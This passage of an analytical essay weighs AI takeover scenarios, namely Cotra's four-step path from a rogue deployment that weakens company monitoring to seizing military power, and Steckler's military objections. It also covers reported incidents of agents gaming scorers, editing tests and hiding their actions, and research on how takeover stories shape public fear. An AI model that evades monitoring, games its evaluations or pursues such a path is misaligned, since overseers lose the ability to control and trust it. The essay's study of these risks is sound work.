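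The sample has other biases. Two of the three incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often the public would see it. The record also includes only incidents that someone detected and disclosed, so it may understate how often they occur.

### From an AI company to hard power

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the early steps could lead to the later ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or read a forbidden answer file, while this one involved over a thousand agents working on long projects and trying to hide what they had done.

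Cotra's possible path has four steps:

1. Agents set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and try to make them loyal to the group.
3. The company hands over more work, until the group controls its operations and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on these systems, so the group can seize hard power.

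Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be *able* to take the first step, establishing a rogue deployment, within six months of the August post, but this isn't a forecast of a takeover in that time. One reader listed seven ways a takeover could happen, including a sudden robot coup and a voluntary handover by people, and doubted that most would be available so soon.

The "50%" is also hard to interpret. Cotra is comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. These have no common unit, and none of them measures access to weapons. The agents also didn't try to stay hidden for long. Cotra concedes this, but argues that they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling human investigators. It is plausible that they had the skills to do so, but that leaves open whether future agents will aim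 for a lasting presence or just a better score.

For the last step to happen, armies need a reason to depend on AI. *Could a company overpower nations*, another of Cotra's posts, argues that countries will need AI to defend themselves against other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers are likely to train the AIs of rival armies in similar ways, so misaligned systems on both sides might cooperate against their governments, as they do in *AI 2027*. Cotra adds that dependence would be dangerous even if the AI obeyed its makers, because one company could hold more power than a state.

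### Steckler's obstacles

Jake Steckler, who once commanded an American army company with roughly $400 million worth of equipment, doubts the last step. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that the recent incidents deserve serious concern but thinks a military takeover is unlikely. He describes three ways an AI could gain enough military power:

- It takes control of existing weapons.
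- It builds its own, in automated factories or with human help.
- It persuades or threatens leaders until the armed forces stand down.

Steckler's evidence is strongest against the first. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its military equipment is physically secured, disconnected from the internet and operated by people. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need someone to switch them on or launch them. Steckler writes that agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of his company's equipment.

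Replacing that equipment would be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Pentagon wants an "AI-first" force, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of autonomous drones.

These facts make a sudden seizure of American weapons much harder to believe, and they are evidence against a takeover by that route within a year or two. They are weaker evidence against a slower takeover. Horses and floppy disks did eventually disappear, and an AI that already controlled its developer might be able to wait, though each extra year would give people another chance to discover it.

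The obstacles also matter less for the third way. An AI that wins over a president doesn't need to fly a helicopter if the crews obey the president's orders. Steckler writes in a Carnegie paper that AI already plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, and expects more difficulty with physical systems. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI first gains influence over the government by giving advice. Soldiers who might refuse a strange order would have less reason to refuse one that looked lawful and avoided a war.

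### Whether the obstacles are independent

Steckler grants that an AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming them all makes the worst scenarios improbable. This holds for obstacles when an AI must overcome all of them. But his three ways of gaining power are alternatives, so each adds to the total chance that an AI gains power.

The obstacles within each way probably aren't independent either, so treating them as independent would understate the danger, as it did for the five-step story with a common cause. For instance, a desperate arms race could lead generals to trust an AI, speed up the replacement of crewed equipment, and leave people less time to recognise the danger.

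Besides an arms race, a very capable AI could be a common cause, since it could design the drones, plan the factories and reassure the generals. Public alarm could have the opposite effect and strengthen every obstacle at once. Steckler expects something close to this when he says that delays would give the world time to become more aware of the risks. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI let a test continue after an alert and took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but after the Hugging Face attack it deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, although this slowed its research somewhat.

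Cotra's path is also a series of steps, each of which could fail. The steps depend on one another, since agents that had disabled a company's monitoring could more easily influence the next model. An objection to the fourth step doesn't rule out the first three, which alone would be a serious loss of control. Whether those three amounted to a takeover would depend on how many important decisions people had left to the company's AI. Both arguments support stopping a rogue deployment early, while it is still a problem for one company's security team.

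### Low risk because of limited ability

METR judged present danger more directly in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

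This fits Steckler's doubts about the present better than his reasons for them. He relies on conditions such as crewed helicopters and slow procurement, which would remain for a while even if AI improved quickly, but METR's reason weakens with each more capable model. METR later estimated faster progress at Anthropic, so the July judgement may not hold for long.

METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

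## What scenarios do to public understanding

Most people have seen a film in which machines turn on their makers, but few will read METR's review of a risk report. People who argue about the influence of takeover stories make three claims: that the stories shape what people fear, that they crowd out concern about harms AI already causes, and that sorting them into kinds helps people reason. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

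### Whether stories make people more afraid

Films about AI reach a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a survey in which 58 per cent of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 per cent had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants described watching science fiction films when researchers asked for their impressions of the term "AI".

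These figures show where people get their images of AI, but not whether those images make them more afraid, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to watch such films. To test whether films increase fear, researchers would have to show one to people picked at random and compare them with people who had not seen it. The closest experiments used news articles rather than films.

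*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and their opening lines on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

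Reading five alarming headlines about existential risk had only a small effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing such a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

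In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, and asked for their views before and after reading it. Afterwards, people saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second. The result was inconclusive for the fear of losing control of AI, which is the measure closest to the fear of a takeover.

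The study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. It also used different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after, which might explain part of the fall in confidence. The result for AI's effect on society is firmer because the same question was used both times.

Another 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Half of the explanations described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and half did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. The Doomsday articles therefore probably affected readers more through the dangers they described than through any suggestion that AI has a mind, although a few human-like verbs suggest a mind much less strongly than a film villain does.

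### Which catastrophes Americans expect

Polls show widespread fear of AI, but the figures depend heavily on the question. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) and Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* report polls that asked how likely such an outcome was. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern.

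| Poll | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Android Central, November 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Android Central, November 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control | 63% |
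| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned about a possible threat to human survival | 73% |

The figures are consistent, since people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. In the YouGov poll, people had to weigh AI against other dangers, and AI ranked behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22).

Some answers also look like agreement with whatever the pollster suggested. In the poll that Android Central reports, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control. At least 24 per cent must therefore have called both likely. Those two beliefs are hard to reconcile, so the 53 per cent who expect AI to destroy humanity may include many people without a settled view.

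The polls are less informative about which kind of catastrophe people expect. According to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a poll in several countries in which job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". These answers distinguish between people and AI as the source of danger, but they don't show whether people who fear a takeover expect it to come by force, by persuasion or by a handover, or what they think would go wrong to allow it.

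YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Old films can't easily explain this difference, because both groups grew up with *The Terminator*. Recent news and politics are more likely causes.

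### Whether they crowd out present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess such risks, disagrees with critics who want to dismiss the subject or treat it as a concern for the distant future.

The most detailed version of this criticism predates ChatGPT. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* summarises four workshops that the society, Britain's national academy of science, held with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018. The more than 150 experts who took part concluded that a few similar stories dominate public debate in the English-speaking West. Film companies prefer projects that resemble earlier successes, and journalists in a hurry use familiar pictures, usually of the Terminator in British coverage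 of AI safety. Unfair decisions by algorithms, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure make less compelling stories, so the public may hear less about them.

The experts worried that governments would then regulate the wrong things, and that research money would go to whatever was prominent in the stories. One person interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

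Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether stories about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, participants who read headlines about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third study, this rise was smaller and not reliable after correction.

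One result did suggest that existential headlines distract readers from immediate harms. In the second study, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would be expected to pass an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold by chance. The third, larger study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. Together the studies are good evidence against a large distraction effect in individual readers, but they don't exclude a small one.

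Participants in all the groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Polls show the same priorities. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41 per cent about it ending the human race. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the leading fear in an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 people. The two kinds of concern can coexist. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that nearly as many say the same about protecting workers.

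However, a person can worry more about everything at once, while politicians and journalists have limited attention, as Bareis and colleagues pointed out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument but concede that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves. An experiment with headlines could not detect this kind of distraction.

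### Film titles as categories

People already sort AI dangers informally, often by film. The BBC's *AI threats* describes a 2023 British television interview with a researcher who had warned of an existential threat. The presenter, who had no experience of the subject, said, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". The Center for AI Safety, the American group that organised the warning, instead cited *WALL-E* (2008), in which robots do everything for people who can barely stand. The BBC then matched more films to the group's list of threats.

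| Threat | Film | What the BBC uses it to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Enfeeblement | *WALL-E* and *Minority Report* | People depend on machines, or on decisions that nobody can explain |
| Weaponisation | *The Terminator* | Armed forces trust AI with decisions about life and death |
| Emergent goals and deception | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | An AI protects its mission in a way nobody expected |
| Misinformation | *The Matrix* | People can't tell what is real |

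A film title works as a quick category because it brings a whole plot to mind. The presenter and the safety group were both talking about catastrophic AI, but *The Terminator* suggests keeping AI away from weapons, while *WALL-E* suggests keeping people able to look after themselves. A viewer who knows only the first film might think that securing the missiles would solve the problem.

But the list mixes criteria, as Boyd's types of story do. Skynet would fit "emergent goals" as well as "weaponisation", since the BBC says it outgrew its programming. Using *The Matrix* as an example of deepfakes leaves out the fact that machines rule humanity in the film.

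People also classify the same fictional AIs differently. The BBC contrasts Skynet with HAL, the computer in *2001*, because HAL arguably does what people told it to. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* quotes a researcher who puts both under "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and worries more about how people use much simpler systems. As a result, two people may mean different failures by "a HAL scenario."

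Fictional titles may be more useful for starting a conversation than for settling one. Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher, told the BBC that she begins with *The Matrix* when clients want to understand deepfakes, then moves on to elections and stock markets. The Royal Society similarly recommends that researchers use a familiar but implausible story to introduce a more accurate one.

### Whether sorting helps people reason

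Hoes and Gilardi, and separately Hou and colleagues, changed what people read about AI. Neither team tested whether giving people a taxonomy improved their reasoning, so the hoped-for benefits of classifying scenarios are much less certain than the effect of a frightening article.

There is some indirect evidence that people can use categories. Hoes and Gilardi checked which of their participants' ratings rose and fell together and found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. The University of Zurich, in its announcement *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, interprets the study as showing that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and take both seriously. This distinction is much coarser than the one between, say, a takeover by force and a gradual handover.

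"P(doom)" is a common term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two estimates may therefore differ only because people define "doom" differently, so it would help to distinguish these outcomes.

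Categories can also mislead, since people tend to judge an event more likely when it is split into several types. A reader who sees five routes to takeover might worry more just because the list is long. A fair test of the categories would give two randomly assigned groups the same scenarios, sorted by route and failure for only one group, and then ask both groups which safeguards would work in a new case. Researchers would need to score the answers, since a change in fear could mean either better or worse understanding.

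### Answering "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman published their stories mainly to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" They add that large institutions need some public support to take certain actions.

One argument for publishing scenarios is that it creates common knowledge, meaning what people know that others know too. Every official in a meeting might privately find a scenario plausible but stay silent because it would seem strange to bring it up first. If the scenario is already public, an official can refer to it without appearing to have invented it.

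Nathan Benaich, who runs an AI investment firm, unintentionally supports their case in the BBC article. He warns against hurried decisions based on "outlandish stories" that make large leaps with no sense of "what the bridge will look like", an objection that a scenario describing the intermediate steps would meet.

Some campaigners think vivid scenarios do more harm than good. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films have given people reference points for loss of control but have also made it seem a matter for "superhero villains" rather than serious policy. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In their view, these habits make both *AI 2027* and the message that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence less effective.

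An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The themes of jobs and children did best, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

This is useful evidence about which messages campaigners should lead with, but it doesn't show that existential messages put people off. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still persuade many people. The test measured which short statements people found compelling. It didn't cover films or full scenarios, what people later did, or the psychological explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and their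 results support the strategy they recommend.

They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war that drew public attention to a catastrophe capable of killing most people. They answer that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, real incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could make takeover scenarios more persuasive over time by giving people something to compare them with.

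### Fatalism and self-fulfilling stories

A reader who fully believes a scenario might conclude that nothing can be done. Critch and Tsimerman's paper seems especially prone to this effect, because it describes five ways for humanity to die and deliberately offers no remedies. Critch and Tsimerman say they present these futures as avoidable possibilities and don't want to discourage hopeful visions that might help bring about good outcomes.

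Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear accidents had helped engineers build safety into their work. Climate change was a less encouraging example in the workshops, because talk of effects decades away can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested.

Current polls don't suggest that most Americans have given up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Fatalists would have little reason to want either. But in Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, a quarter thought AI was likely to cause extinction and still didn't put it among their two most important issues. Some of them may be fatalists, while others may think the danger is distant or, as Jain argues, treat it as theoretical until it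 affects their own lives. None of these polls recorded whether people had read a scenario, so they can't show how scenarios affect hope.

Takeover stories may also affect how AI systems behave. Language models learn from text that can include film plots, forum posts and public scenarios, so a model might learn from them that an AI in a certain situation deceives people or resists being switched off. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about killing by AI, systems that imitate human behaviour pick up a desire to survive in a similar way. The 2026 incidents neither confirm nor rule out this effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly reasoned about how to fool a scorer, which is a simpler explanation than imitation of Skynet, but a habit learned from stories need not appear in a model's stated reasoning. Researchers could test for the effect by training otherwise identical models with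 and without such stories and comparing their behaviour. If the stories did make models behave worse, developers could leave them out of the training data, and writers could still publish them.
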